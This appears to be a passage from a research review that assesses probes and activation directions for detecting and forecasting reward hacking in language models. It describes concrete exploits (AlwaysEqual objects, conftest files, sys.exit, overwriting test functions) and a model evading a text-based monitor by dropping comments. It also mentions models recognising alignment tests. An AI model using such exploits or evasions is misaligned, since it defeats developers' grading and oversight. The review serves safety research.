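Wilhelm and colleagues also studied timing, using their classifier that distinguishes a hack-trained copy of a model from an ordinary one. They made the two copies of each model (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Falcon3 7B) by training a hack adapter and a control adapter. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour without changing its original weights. The hacking examples came from the School of Reward Hacks dataset. To score a response, the researchers averaged the classifier's output over tokens and the last four layers, and they classed the response as a hack if the average was 0.5 or more.

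The monitor was then tested on held-out adapters trained on mixtures with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples. The average score rose with the share of hacking examples in all three models, though it levelled off in Qwen at the higher shares. So the monitor can pick up a trace of hacking data in the activations of an unfamiliar adapter, which could help someone vet an adapter that another person trained.

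The trace may still reflect style or subject, since these change along with the share of hacking examples. Ruling this out would require an adapter trained on honest answers to the same prompts. The 5% adapter's higher scores would also help in finding a latent tendency only if they appeared on answers in which it didn't hack, and the averages don't show whether they did.

Wilhelm and colleagues checked the monitor's verdicts on individual answers against GPT-4o's. For the mixed adapters, the F1 score was between 0.76 and 0.95. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are hacks with the share of hacks that the monitor flags, and it depends heavily on how common hacks are. If GPT-4o judged 90% of an adapter's answers to be hacks, a monitor that flagged everything would score 0.95. The control adapters all scored 1.000, although they presumably hacked rarely or never, so the calculation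 may also count correctly identified honest answers. These scores make it hard to tell how well the monitor spots a hack in a single response.

When the models reasoned before answering, Llama's score started high and then fell, while Qwen's rose towards the end. Falcon's rose late for the adapters trained on data with 5% and 10% hacking examples and was more even for the others. These patterns held for reasoning lengths from 64 to 512 tokens. Wilhelm and colleagues take these patterns as evidence that a monitor can often spot misaligned computation well before the final answer.

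But because the labels identify the adapter, the curves show where in a response the two adapters are easiest to tell apart, which may not be where a hack begins. Llama's hack adapter might have a recognisable way of starting its reasoning. The researchers also found that asking for reasoning tended to raise the scores of the Llama and Falcon adapters trained with 5% and 10% hacking examples. But they scored the reasoning in one condition and the answer in the other, so the increase could come from the difference between the two kinds of text.

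Meek and colleagues noticed spikes in long agent transcripts before the model mentioned or carried out a hack. These spikes are a more direct sign of anticipation, but the observation came from inspecting transcripts. In the experiments described here, the high accuracies come when much or all of the response is already written. So far, these probes have been shown to recognise hacks as the model writes them, but have not been shown to anticipate them.

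### Probes compared with reading the text

Recognising a hack is still worthwhile if the probe does it more accurately, sooner or more efficiently than a check on the text. In the arithmetic experiment, the probe was not more accurate. Its AUC was 0.998, while a program that compared the model's answer with the number in the prompt identified every hack. The size of the answer alone gave an AUC of 0.98, because ignoring minus signs makes the total larger.

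The researcher tried to produce a less obvious hack by requiring at least four lines of working. The model could still have hacked by writing some plausible steps and ending with the copied number. It learned to do the arithmetic instead, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. The hack rate reached 6% once and immediately fell back. In this set-up, any hack that was common enough to train a probe on was also easy to see.

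*hacktrace* covers a wider range of hacks and uses stronger text detectors. One detector uses 22 simple features of the final files, such as whether the model removed a test case and how many of the expected outputs appear in its solution, and another uses word frequencies. The researchers also fine-tuned CodeBERT, a small language model for code, and asked Qwen3-8B itself whether each submission took a shortcut.

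| Detector, on finished attempts | AUC, all problems | Editable tests | Read-only tests | Hacks caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 | 92% |
| 22 features of the files | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 | 75% |
| CodeBERT | 0.969 | 0.981 | 0.945 | not reported |
| Word frequencies | 0.953 | 0.946 | 0.967 | 83% |
| Asking Qwen3-8B | 0.785 | 0.672 | 0.995 | 68% |
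| Activations and file features together | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 99% |

Activations and the simple file features have nearly the same AUC. When the tests are editable, the file features do better, catching 93% of hacks at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 71% for activations. Altering a test file leaves obvious evidence. On Llama 3.1 8B, a check that recorded only whether test.py had changed reached an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.920 for the activation detector.

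Activations do better when the tests are read-only, but in 93% of those hacks the model names the shortcut in a code comment. Among read-only attempts that passed the visible tests, seven features of the solution file reached an AUC of 0.983, and the researchers write that activations "add little accuracy" for these attempts.

Still, the activations contain information that the file features miss, since combining the two catches 99% of hacks. Activation detectors also pick up more than telltale words. On a set of solutions without words such as "hardcode" or "expected", a related activation detector still reached 0.980. When the researchers used the word-frequency detector as a training penalty, the model learned to evade it, mostly by leaving out comments. An activation detector not used in the penalty still flagged 96% of the hacks.

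However, the labels limit what any of these comparisons can show. GPT-5.4 assigned the *hacktrace* labels after looking at the final files and test results, so a capable reader could find every hack labelled in the data. Wilhelm and colleagues used GPT-4o for the same purpose. A probe can match such a judge with less compute, but data labelled this way can't show that the probe catches hacks the judge would miss.

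Some evidence from other behaviours suggests that probes depend on the text more than their users might expect. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes meant to detect sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). Removing tokens that gave the behaviour away, such as those in the system prompt or the written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUC by 0.08 to 0.38. A probe that depends on the model's stated intentions would be least reliable when the model doesn't state them.

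Probes can add more when the text is misleading. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) studied whether reasoning models would respond safely to harmful requests. A linear probe on the activations during reasoning predicted this better than text monitors or human readers, who were often misled by reasoning that did not match the outcome. The probe could also predict the outcome before the reasoning finished. This gives some support for reading activations to predict reward hacking, but a refusal may be easier to predict than an exploit that the model has to discover while working on a problem.

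*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* proposes a way to detect hacks that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning, without using activations. The method cuts the reasoning off at different points and checks how early the model can earn a high reward. Exploiting a loophole usually takes less effort than doing the task, so unusually early success is suspicious.

Probes need little compute. The main *hacktrace* detector adds about 3 milliseconds per turn, roughly an eighth of the time the model takes to generate one token. Text detectors can also need little compute. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small text encoder on agent transcripts and reached an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.951 for a language model acting as judge. At a 5% false-positive rate, the encoder caught 83% of hacks and the judge caught 71%. The encoder cost about one ten-thousandth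 as much per transcript.

The remaining possible advantage is earlier detection. A probe can give a score halfway through a line of code, when a program that analyses finished files may have nothing to work with. But a text classifier can also score half a response, and *hacktrace* reports scores on unfinished turns only for detectors that use activations. Nobody yet knows how much of the 0.917 at the halfway point a text classifier would have achieved on the same tokens.

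It is also unclear how well these probes would detect an unfamiliar loophole. When the *hacktrace* researchers left test tampering out of the training examples, the main detector's AUC on test tampering fell from 0.968 to 0.764, though leaving out hard-coded answers barely affected its ability to detect them. On a different coding task with no test file, the main detector's AUC was 0.634, while a detector that combined the token scores differently reached 0.917. The ranking was reversed when the detectors were trained only on editable tests and then used on read-only ones, with the main detector at 0.959 and the other at 0.671. A developer would have had no obvious way to know in advance which detector to use.

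The scores of honest answers matter most for detecting a latent tendency. The two read-only prompts in *hacktrace* allow a rough check, since the model cheated in about 22% of attempts under one and 0.9% under the other. Honest answers under the second prompt scored only 0.15 standard deviations lower on the main detector. On the other activation detectors, the difference ranged from almost zero to about 0.8 standard deviations. Even the larger differences may reflect the prompts' different wording. Training also did little to make the detectors pick up the model's inclination to cheat, because the training data labelled honest answers as negatives even when the model was often cheating on the same problem.

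## Do internal signals forecast hacking during training before the hack rate rises?

A forecast during training has to work on checkpoints whose samples contain few or no hacks. The most detailed attempt is the June 2026 study by Beigi and colleagues, whose main forecast relied on the model's answers to questions about exploits. The model's activations changed in the same order as its answers. But the researchers derived the activation directions from a checkpoint that already hacked heavily, so they could not have used them to give an earlier warning in that run.

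### What PRIME measures

Beigi and colleagues think a model learns three skills from a flawed reward, which they call PRIME (Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation). The skills are judging whether code does the intended task, predicting whether the flawed tests would accept it, and explaining how code could pass those tests without doing the task. The researchers expected the skills to appear in this order, before the model began to hack regularly.

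Qwen2.5-Coder-14B was trained on competitive programming problems from CodeContests, with the Python testing tool pytest as the grader. The setup left three exploits open. A solution could return an "AlwaysEqual" object, which counts as equal to anything the test compares it with. It could add a conftest file, which pytest loads automatically and which can change the test results. Or it could call sys.exit to end the program before any test failed.

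During training, the share of solutions that passed the flawed tests climbed to 86%. The share that passed the full tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. The hack rate rose over the last sixty steps and levelled off at about 65%.

The researchers looked for the three skills in the model's written reasoning, in its answers to direct questions and in its activations. The direct questions concerned a fixed set $D$ of hacked solutions, and the two judge models that rated the answers from 0 to 5 were GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. After converting the ratings to high (4 or 5) or low, the judges agreed with each other 94% of the time, and their combined verdict matched human labels on 92% of the answers checked. The main score at training step $t$ is

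$$\Phi_t = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[C_{i,t} \ge 4,\; P_{i,t} \ge 4,\; E_{i,t} \ge 4\big],$$

where $C$, $P$ and $E$ are the ratings for correctness, predicted acceptance and exploit explanation. A score of 0.35 means that the model gave highly rated answers to all three questions for 35% of the hacked solutions.

Direct questions revealed more than the model's written reasoning, which lacked about a third of the exploit explanations the model gave when asked. The model wasn't necessarily hiding anything, because a model can solve or cheat on a problem without explaining the exploit, whereas the question asks for an explanation.

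The researchers also used these ratings to fit one activation direction per skill. On held-out examples, the directions for correctness, acceptance and exploit explanation had AUCs of 0.86, 0.90 and 0.85. Their AUCs were still 0.81 to 0.86 on a type of exploit left out of the fitting, and directions fitted to shuffled labels did little better than chance. The directions therefore captured something more general than the code of one familiar exploit.

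### The order of onset

Beigi and colleagues counted a skill as present once its measure passed 0.25, and hacking as sustained once the hack rate was at least 25% at two consecutive evaluations.

| | Onset in direct answers | Onset in activations | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | step 27 | step 22 | 22 |
| Predicting acceptance | step 47 | step 43 | 28 |
| Explaining the exploit | step 103 | step 96 | 34 |
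| Sustained hacking | step 164 | | |

The order fits the hypothesis, but it may also reflect how hard the questions are. Explaining a specific exploit is harder than saying whether code looks correct, so a model improving steadily on all three questions would probably reach the threshold for explanation last.

Some of the early rise in "judging correctness", the earliest skill, may also have come from confident mistakes. The judges were told to give a 4 for a clear assessment of whether the code does the task, even if that assessment is wrong. At step 40, after the correctness measure had passed its threshold, the model's reasoning still defended the hacked solution as correct in 82% of cases and acknowledged that the output was wrong in only 11%. By step 200, these figures were 14% and 74%. The combined score $\Phi$ is less affected because it also requires a specific account of the exploit.

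The activations crossed their thresholds four to seven steps before the direct answers did. This lead is small and depends on where the thresholds fall on two different scales. It is also weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because the directions were trained to predict the answers the model was about to give.

### The forecast

The forecast used the combined score from direct answers. The average score across runs passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. Sustained hacking was more than 60 steps away at a score of 0.15 and about 20 steps away at 0.55.

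Both curves rise during training, so one could lead the other even if they were unrelated. Beigi and colleagues therefore took 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking began and grouped them by current hack rate and score. The table shows each group's average hack rate twenty steps later.

| Current hack rate | Low score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
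| 5–15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

A high-scoring checkpoint that hardly hacked went on to hack 37% of the time, compared with 25% for a low-scoring checkpoint that was already hacking 15–30% of the time. This is the best evidence so far that questioning a model can reveal something its hack rate does not.

However, the top row groups checkpoints with quite different hack rates. Suppose that training multiplies the odds of hacking by the same factor at every step, and that a checkpoint with a 4% hack rate reaches 37% in twenty steps. A checkpoint starting at 0.4% would then reach only about 5%. Those are the two figures in the top row, and this calculation doesn't use the score. Small differences in a low hack rate matter in practice. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), which is unrelated to PRIME, a rewarded word that started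 in 0.31% of responses took 45 training steps to reach half of them, while one that started in 1.56% took 18. A sample of 300 responses would usually distinguish a 4% hack rate from 0.4%, since it would contain about twelve hacks at the higher rate and one at the lower.

This explanation doesn't work for the bottom row. With the same growth in the odds, a 15% hack rate would have reached the run's ceiling within twenty steps, but low-scoring checkpoints in this group averaged only 25%. Perhaps many of their hacks were accidents. The study defines a hack only by test results, so it could include clumsy code that exploits nothing. Such code may give training little to build on. If so, the score helps distinguish accidental hacks from the start of a strategy.

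The step number is a simpler possible predictor than the score. Among checkpoints with equally low hack rates, those with high scores probably came later in training, closer to the rise in the hack rate. If so, a developer who had seen earlier runs of the same recipe could have made a similar forecast from the step number alone. Ruling this out would require comparing checkpoints from different runs that have the same hack rate at the same step.

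Such a comparison would matter because runs of the same recipe can start hacking at quite different times. When Deng and colleagues used five runs to predict the median onset in five more runs of the same recipe, they were off by 24% on average, and by 45% for one ordering of the exercises. In a run that starts hacking at step 164, an error of 24% would be about 39 steps, nearly as long as PRIME's lead. A score that showed whether a particular run would start hacking earlier or later than usual would be very useful, but the average curves don't show whether PRIME can do this.

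### Directions fitted with hindsight

Beigi and colleagues needed many high-rated and many low-rated answers to fit the activation directions. The best supply came at step 200, 36 steps after sustained hacking began, so they fitted the directions there, froze them, and applied them to earlier checkpoints. This is a reasonable way to study how a skill developed, but the direction that detected exploit explanations at step 96 was not available until step 200.

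Applying a direction from step 200 to earlier checkpoints can also distort the timing, because training changes how a model represents things. An earlier checkpoint could have the same skill but represent it along another direction, so it would score low. The onset at step 96 might then be when the representation settled into its final form. The direct answers are some reassurance, because they don't depend on the directions and give nearly the same timing.

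How far directions move during reinforcement learning seems to vary widely. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a version trained by GRPO. In each model, one direction perfectly separated reasoning problems from factual questions, but the two models' directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.45. The distinction was easy, since word frequencies alone gave an AUC of 0.99. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026), however, found cosine similarities of at least 0.99 for three general concepts, including shortcuts. Neither study followed a direction for explaining exploits, so the stability of the PRIME directions is an open question.

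A developer could choose the direction, layer and alarm threshold using a finished run, then apply them unchanged to new runs with different random seeds and loopholes. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) reports a similar forward test within one training run, using probes that predict task performance. One type of probe, trained on the checkpoint at step 200,000, still had an AUC of about 0.75 on the final checkpoint, while another type dropped from 0.67 to 0.56.

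Reward hacking can also be forecast before a run, at least from samples. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) recorded their predictions before ten runs and correctly named the loophole that the model would exploit first in nine of them. Beigi and colleagues have not tested their activation directions in a comparable way.

### What the questions measure

The prompts that produce a PRIME score already contain much of what a model would otherwise have to discover on its own. One of them shows the model a hacked solution and asks whether there is "a concrete mechanism" by which the solution could pass a proxy evaluator despite failing the task. The model has to review someone else's code, but it doesn't have to think of looking for a loophole or choose to use one.

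The score therefore measures an ability, and Beigi and colleagues call PRIME a capability. The score can still forecast hacking if lacking that ability is what keeps a model from hacking. It would be a poor guide for a model that can already explain every exploit before training, as many current models probably could, because its score would start near the maximum and have little room to rise.

The same applies to the activations, because the researchers recorded them while the model was reading these questions. The results show that the model represents an exploit when someone asks about one, but not whether those representations are active while it works on an ordinary programming problem. Monitoring the model's inclination to hack would require knowing whether they are.

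The PRIME score could also miss some hacks. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that a model can reward-hack from a narrow habit, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about the reward. Such a model could have a high hack rate and a low score.

### Changing the reward

Beigi and colleagues also copied the model at step 180, when it hacked 40% of the time and scored 0.74. They continued training the copies with different rewards, without telling the model about the change.

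Each of three copies had two of the exploits closed and one left open. The model moved to the open exploit, which accounted for 85–91% of its hacks sixty steps later. Its hack rate with that exploit was 61% for AlwaysEqual, 54% for conftest and 49% for sys.exit. Its ability to explain the open exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of that exploit did. This is useful evidence that explanation comes before use, because both measurements concern the same exploit. But the model had already learned to hack, and the lead was less than half the 40-step lead in the original run.

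Another copy, described earlier, trained on the gold reward until it hacked only 3% of the time, but its score stayed at about 0.73. In the original run, sustained hacking began about 20 steps after the score reached 0.55. This copy's score was well above that for 80 steps, yet its hack rate stayed low. The score therefore forecasts hacking only while the reward can still be exploited, and a developer who fixed the grader would keep getting false alarms.

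The result also shows that the score does not track the model's inclination to hack, if inclination means how often it hacks of its own accord. That rate fell by more than 90%, while the score barely changed. It makes more sense to say that the model stopped using an ability it still had.

When the researchers restored the flawed reward, sustained hacking returned in only 22 steps. They see the persistent score as consistent with this quick return, which suggests that the score measures how readily a model relearns hacking. But the original 164 steps include a long period in which the model hardly hacked, whereas the gold-trained copy restarted with a 3% hack rate. In the original training, the hack rate of high-scoring checkpoints had risen from under 5% to 37% in twenty steps. The relearning was not unusually fast by comparison, and the 3% of responses that were still hacks may have been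 enough to restart sustained hacking.

Another copy, trained on random rewards, could have helped show whether the score measures readiness to hack. Over 70 steps, its score fell to about 0.15, the level of an honest model, while 4–7% of its responses still looked like hacks. Its hack rate was therefore close to the gold-trained copy's, but its score was much lower. However, the researchers restored the flawed reward only for the gold-trained copy. If they had also restored it for the random-reward copy, a slow return to hacking would have supported the idea that the score measures readiness, while a return in about 22 steps would have suggested that the remaining hacks were what mattered. Random rewards may also have damaged the model's general ability to analyse code, which would have made either result harder to interpret.

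*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes tests of OpenAI's o3 using prompts that give an instruction and hint that the opposite response will earn a reward. Late checkpoints from capabilities training followed the hint more often than early ones, and the released model followed it less often than the late checkpoints. One commenter on the post argued that safety training had mostly made o3 avoid such behaviour for the right reasons. Another replied that o3 still reward-hacks in use and behaves better partly because it recognises alignment tests. Low hack rates after corrective training are compatible with either view. A steady PRIME score is too, because knowing how an exploit works doesn't show that a model wants to use it.

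Højmark and colleagues measure inclination more directly. They fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents that make opposite claims about what graders reward. In each version, an authority such as the user or the developer prefers the reverse. If each copy then favors what its documents say graders reward, the model is acting on its beliefs about the reward. The gap between the two copies' behavior grew between early and late checkpoints of an o3 training run. It also grew from 33 to 86 percentage points on one coding-style test when gpt-oss-120b was trained to reward-hack. The method needs two rounds of fine-tuning for each checkpoint, and these results do not test whether a large gap at one checkpoint predicts more hacking later.

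### Removing the directions

Beigi and colleagues also tested whether the three PRIME activation directions affect hacking. Removing all three lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions, directions from shuffled labels or directions for coding success did. Adding the PRIME directions raised the hack rate. When no grader was mentioned, removing the PRIME directions lowered coding accuracy only from 61% to 59%, while removing the coding-success directions lowered it to 44%.

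Removing the directions did not turn the hacks into honest solutions. It reduced narrow (partly correct) solutions as well as hacks, and increased ordinary failures. The directions seem to help the model produce whatever the tests will accept, by cheating or otherwise. The researchers therefore take the result as evidence that the directions play a causal role, not as a clean way to prevent hacking.

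This also doesn't show that the early rise in PRIME leads to hacking. A direction that a model uses once it has learned to hack may have developed along with the hacking. To test for causation, researchers could suppress the directions from the start of a run and see whether hacking still rises. They would have to take the directions from an earlier run, so the test would depend on whether directions transfer between runs.

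### Other models and other behaviour

The researchers repeated the training on models of other sizes and families. These are the scores and hack rates at the end of training.

| Model | PRIME score | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.10 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.62 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.78 | 65% |
| OLMo | 0.60 | 45–50% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.65 | 45–50% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.74 | above 48% |
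| OLMo, instruction-tuned | 0.68 | above 48% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.82 | 48% |

Among the Qwen base models, the score and the hack rate rose together with size. General ability could explain this, since a very small model may be unable to describe an exploit or carry one out. The instruction-tuned models all scored higher than their base versions, perhaps partly because they are better at answering questions. The tuned Llama had the highest score but a lower hack rate than the other tuned models, which Beigi and colleagues attribute to its safety training. A threshold that works for one model could therefore mislead for another. These figures come from the end of training, so they show that the score and hacking occur together in several models, but not that the score forecasts hacking in them.

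The PRIME score also tracked bad behaviour outside coding. The researchers tested each checkpoint on questions that others had designed to reveal "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow task makes a model give harmful answers in general. Across checkpoints, the score accounted for 77% of the variation in the rate of misaligned answers. The researchers recognise that two quantities that both rise during training will often correlate this strongly, so they put more weight on timing. The score rose about 45 steps before the rate of misaligned answers did. But hacking rose sharply at about the same time as the score, so the hack rate may have tracked misalignment just as closely.

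No independent group appears to have replicated the PRIME forecast. The nearest thing to outside support comes from much larger models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, which reports that the model increasingly tracked whether its training environment could be exploited for reward, and that this sometimes affected its behaviour. This fits the idea that models learn to recognise exploitable rewards during training, but we can't tell from it how many steps of warning such a signal would give, or whether it would appear in a model that had not yet begun to hack.

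## What can be read from a model before reinforcement learning begins?

Beigi and colleagues made their forecast from checkpoints partway through a run, which is easier than forecasting from the starting model alone. No published study appears to have ranked models or tasks by their activations before a run and then compared the ranking with later hack rates, but some research comes close and suggests what such a test would need.

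### A shortcut direction in the starting model

Wu and Tang's directions for shortcuts, deception and awareness of evaluation are available before reinforcement learning because they come from pairs of contrasting sentences, not from examples of hacking. In one shortcut pair, the speaker works somewhere that rewards closing support tickets. The speaker plans to close tickets without fixing anything in one sentence and to fix the underlying problem in the other.

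*From Rebound to Remedy* followed these directions through GRPO training on medium and hard LeetCode exercises. It mainly used Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, which date from late 2024, before developers routinely trained models on automatically checked tasks. Any hacking therefore probably came from the new training rather than from earlier reinforcement learning. In one condition, but not in the control, the model could overwrite the function that tested its code, although the prompt never suggested doing so.

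The directions barely moved during training, so a developer could find a shortcut direction beforehand and go on using it.

The shortcut direction was just as stable in models that learned to hack as in models that didn't. Its stability shows that the starting model can represent shortcuts, which it needs to do to understand a sentence about them, but not that the model is disposed to take them. If activations reveal that disposition, they would have to do so through the score, which measures how far they lie along the direction while the model works.

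The average shortcut score rose with the hack rate when the model could overwrite the tests, and stayed flat when it could not. The score also separated hacks from other responses with an AUC of 0.97, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style had AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.57. Scores along the deception direction rose modestly in both models, while those along the evaluation-awareness direction rose in Phi but hardly changed in Llama.

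These results do not show that hacking can be predicted before training. Phi hacked 99.9% of the time after training with access to the tests and 2.5% of the time after training without it. Both runs began with the same model, so no reading of that model alone could have predicted the difference. A useful reading would have to predict which of several starting models will hack when all of them have the same loophole, and this study compared too few models to test that.

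### The models were already trying to hack

Reading a few samples would also have revealed the tendency in these models, because a large share of responses tried to rewrite the tests from the first step. These attempts earned little reward because the rewritten tests still contained real checks, which the models' own solutions usually failed.

Between about steps 10 and 25, the models mostly tried to solve the exercises honestly. They then went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail, and hacking became their main behavior. Wu and Tang saw this three-phase pattern in both models across five random seeds.

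A tester who counted only successful hacks might have thought the starting models were fairly safe, and then been reassured by the honest phase. This is another reason to count all attempts. It would also help to know the shortcut score during the first ten steps, when the models were tampering without success. The score may track the inclination to tamper if it was already high then, or something about the code that succeeded if it rose only with the later hacks.

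Whether hacking returned depended partly on how much reward the models could earn without it. When the researchers used easier exercises, Phi kept solving them and never went back to hacking, but Llama still went back. The researchers also limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update, and hacking returned sooner when the limit was lower. A forecast based only on the starting model would miss these effects.

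### Which token does the score come from?

*From Rebound to Remedy* does not make clear whether the shortcut score comes from activations before or after the model writes its code. When analyzing training, the paper projects the activations of "each rollout" onto the direction, but when describing its method for reducing hacking, it specifies the last token of the prompt.

Read literally, the second description cannot be right. The method gives each response a score $s_i$ and compares it with the other responses to the same prompt:

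$$z_i = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\max(\sigma_s, 0.1)},$$

where $\bar{s}$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group. It then reduces the reward of responses for which $z_i$ is positive. Since all responses to a prompt share the activations at its last token, every $z_i$ would be zero, and the method would do nothing.

The better of the penalty's two versions cut the final hack rate from 99.9% to 24.9% in Phi and from 78.9% to 15.1% in Llama. Using a judge model's verdict on the text as the penalty instead gave 31.6% and 23.6%. Because the penalty based on the shortcut score worked, the score must have come from activations that differed between responses, most likely at the end of each response. The paper's list of training settings neither confirms nor rules this out. If this interpretation is correct, the direction was available before training, but the score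 was computed from code that the model had already written.

### Documents that change how much a model hacks

To test whether activations reveal a latent tendency, researchers need models that behave alike now but will behave differently after further training. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Hu, Wright and colleagues, may have produced such models by continuing the pretraining of several models on invented documents about Claude. In one set of documents Claude always reward-hacks when it can, and in the other it never does. Both sets discuss reward hacking at length, but neither contains an example of a model doing it.

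The researchers then gave the models tasks that invited hacking, let them reason in a scratchpad, and told them nobody would read it. The table shows results for XL, the largest model in an internal series, and for a version of Claude Haiku.

| | No documents | Claude hacks | Claude never hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL: hack rate | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku: hack rate | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| XL: reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
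| Haiku: reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The effect had exceptions, since the pro-hacking documents did not increase hacking in the second-largest model and the anti-hacking documents did not reduce it in the smallest. The definition of a hack was also loose enough to include a product review with too many superlatives.

Overwriting a test is a clearer case. After brief reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of answers, the Haiku model trained on pro-hacking documents tried to overwrite tests in 0.09% of responses. The rate was 0.02% for the model trained on neither set of documents and 0.01% for the one trained on anti-hacking documents. Even at the highest rate, a sample of 1,000 responses would have about a 41% chance of containing no attempts.

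More realistic post-training removed most of these differences, but one experiment suggests that some can return. Hu and colleagues first trained the models to be helpful, and afterward every model rarely reasoned about reward. They then used reinforcement learning with a grader that accepted both honest solutions and hacks. Every model hacked more, and those trained on the pro-hacking documents reasoned about reward substantially more often than the others.

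This looks like a latent tendency, because a difference that barely showed in the samples became obvious after further training. But the clear difference was in the models' reasoning, and the researchers don't report that the same models also hacked more than the others. They describe the work as preliminary and did not examine activations.

Researchers could use the same approach to test whether activations distinguish these models before the final round of training. The anti-hacking documents would make a good control because they use words related to reward hacking about as often as the pro-hacking documents do. A probe that detects only whether a model was trained on text about the subject should therefore score both models highly.

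### Early signs of emergent misalignment

Researchers have also looked for early internal signs of emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that narrow training can cause. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on bad advice and insecure code, then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find what had changed inside the model. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In the models they examined, the increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned copies from the others.

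The researchers then mixed correct and incorrect training examples in different proportions. Copies trained on health advice became misaligned when 25% of it was wrong, but copies trained on code did so only when 75% of it was insecure. The toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the training data was incorrect, while the misalignment score was still zero.

They found a similar gap in a copy of GPT-4o they fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of cheating on coding tests. This copy scored zero on the misalignment test, but the feature was more active in it than in a copy trained on honest examples. In other tests, the cheating copy was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

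In both cases, activations showed a change that one behavioural test missed. But the researchers made these measurements after fine-tuning, and the copy trained to cheat was already a reward hacker. The mixtures also produced separate models rather than successive stages of one model. Nobody continued training the 5% copies to see whether they became misaligned sooner than others, so these results don't show that the feature predicts what a model will do later.

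The team had chosen the feature by studying models that were already misaligned. When they ranked features without using the misalignment test, it was still among the 100 that had increased most, but someone would have had to recognise its importance. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment training strengthened similar features in four open-weight models, including features for deception and sarcasm. The result is therefore not limited to GPT-4o, but this paper also compared models before and after fine-tuning.

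In another approach, Chen and colleagues (2025) project training data onto a persona vector, an activation direction for a character trait, to predict how fine-tuning will shift that trait. This suits fine-tuning because the data exist in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its training data during the run, so beforehand a developer could project only the starting model's samples, which would not contain a latent hack. Projecting hacks written by someone else might show how the model would change if it discovered them, but not whether it would discover them.

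### Predictions made before fine-tuning

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's activations from before fine-tuning to predict how harmful its answer to each question would be after fine-tuning on bad examples. They recorded the activations on several hundred questions about harmful subjects and 1,414 everyday questions, without any answers. The predictions accounted for 20–50% of the variation in harmfulness between questions.

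For reward hacking, the equivalent would be predicting which exercises a model will learn to hack. That would be useful, but it is different from predicting whether one model will hack more than another. The activations may also have reflected little more than each question's subject. A question about drugs leaves more room for a harmful answer than one about spreadsheets, so a classifier given only the questions might have predicted which ones would get harmful answers equally well.

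Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used the first training update instead of activations alone. For each of 75 groups of prompts, Nadaf measured the margin $\mathcal{M}_i$, which is how much more probable a misaligned answer was than an aligned one, on a logarithmic scale. The reading was

$$R_i = \nabla \mathcal{M}_i \cdot u,$$

where $u$ is the direction in which the first update would move the model's weights. A positive value means that the update would make the misaligned answer relatively more likely. These readings had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with how far the margins had actually moved, up to 375 steps later.

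Most of the forecast's apparent strength came from some prompts having margins that were easy to move. The readings worked about as well for a harmless version of the training data, which presented the same insecure code as teaching material. When the models answered freely, those trained on the harmless version gave more misaligned answers (4.5–8.0%, compared with 1.8–5.2%). The readings therefore predicted changes in probability but not which model would behave worse.

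Nadaf also found a set of directions in the starting model that affected what it learned later. They came from the difference between activations when a system prompt described the speaker as reckless and when it described the speaker as cautious. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad examples reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. Removing random directions had no effect on misaligned answers. The original model gave no misaligned answers in 400 samples even though it already had these directions, so, as with the shortcut direction, a model can have the internal structure for bad behaviour without being inclined towards it.

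### What a reading would have to beat

The obvious alternative to reading activations is measuring the starting hack rate. In Prime Intellect's experiments with secretly rewarded words in Llama-3.2-1B, the link between a word's starting rate and how fast it took over was fairly regular above about 1% of responses but flattened below that. "Ocean" started at 0.47% and took 44 steps to reach half of all responses, while "copper" started at 0.31% and took 45. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had not quite reached half after 100 steps.

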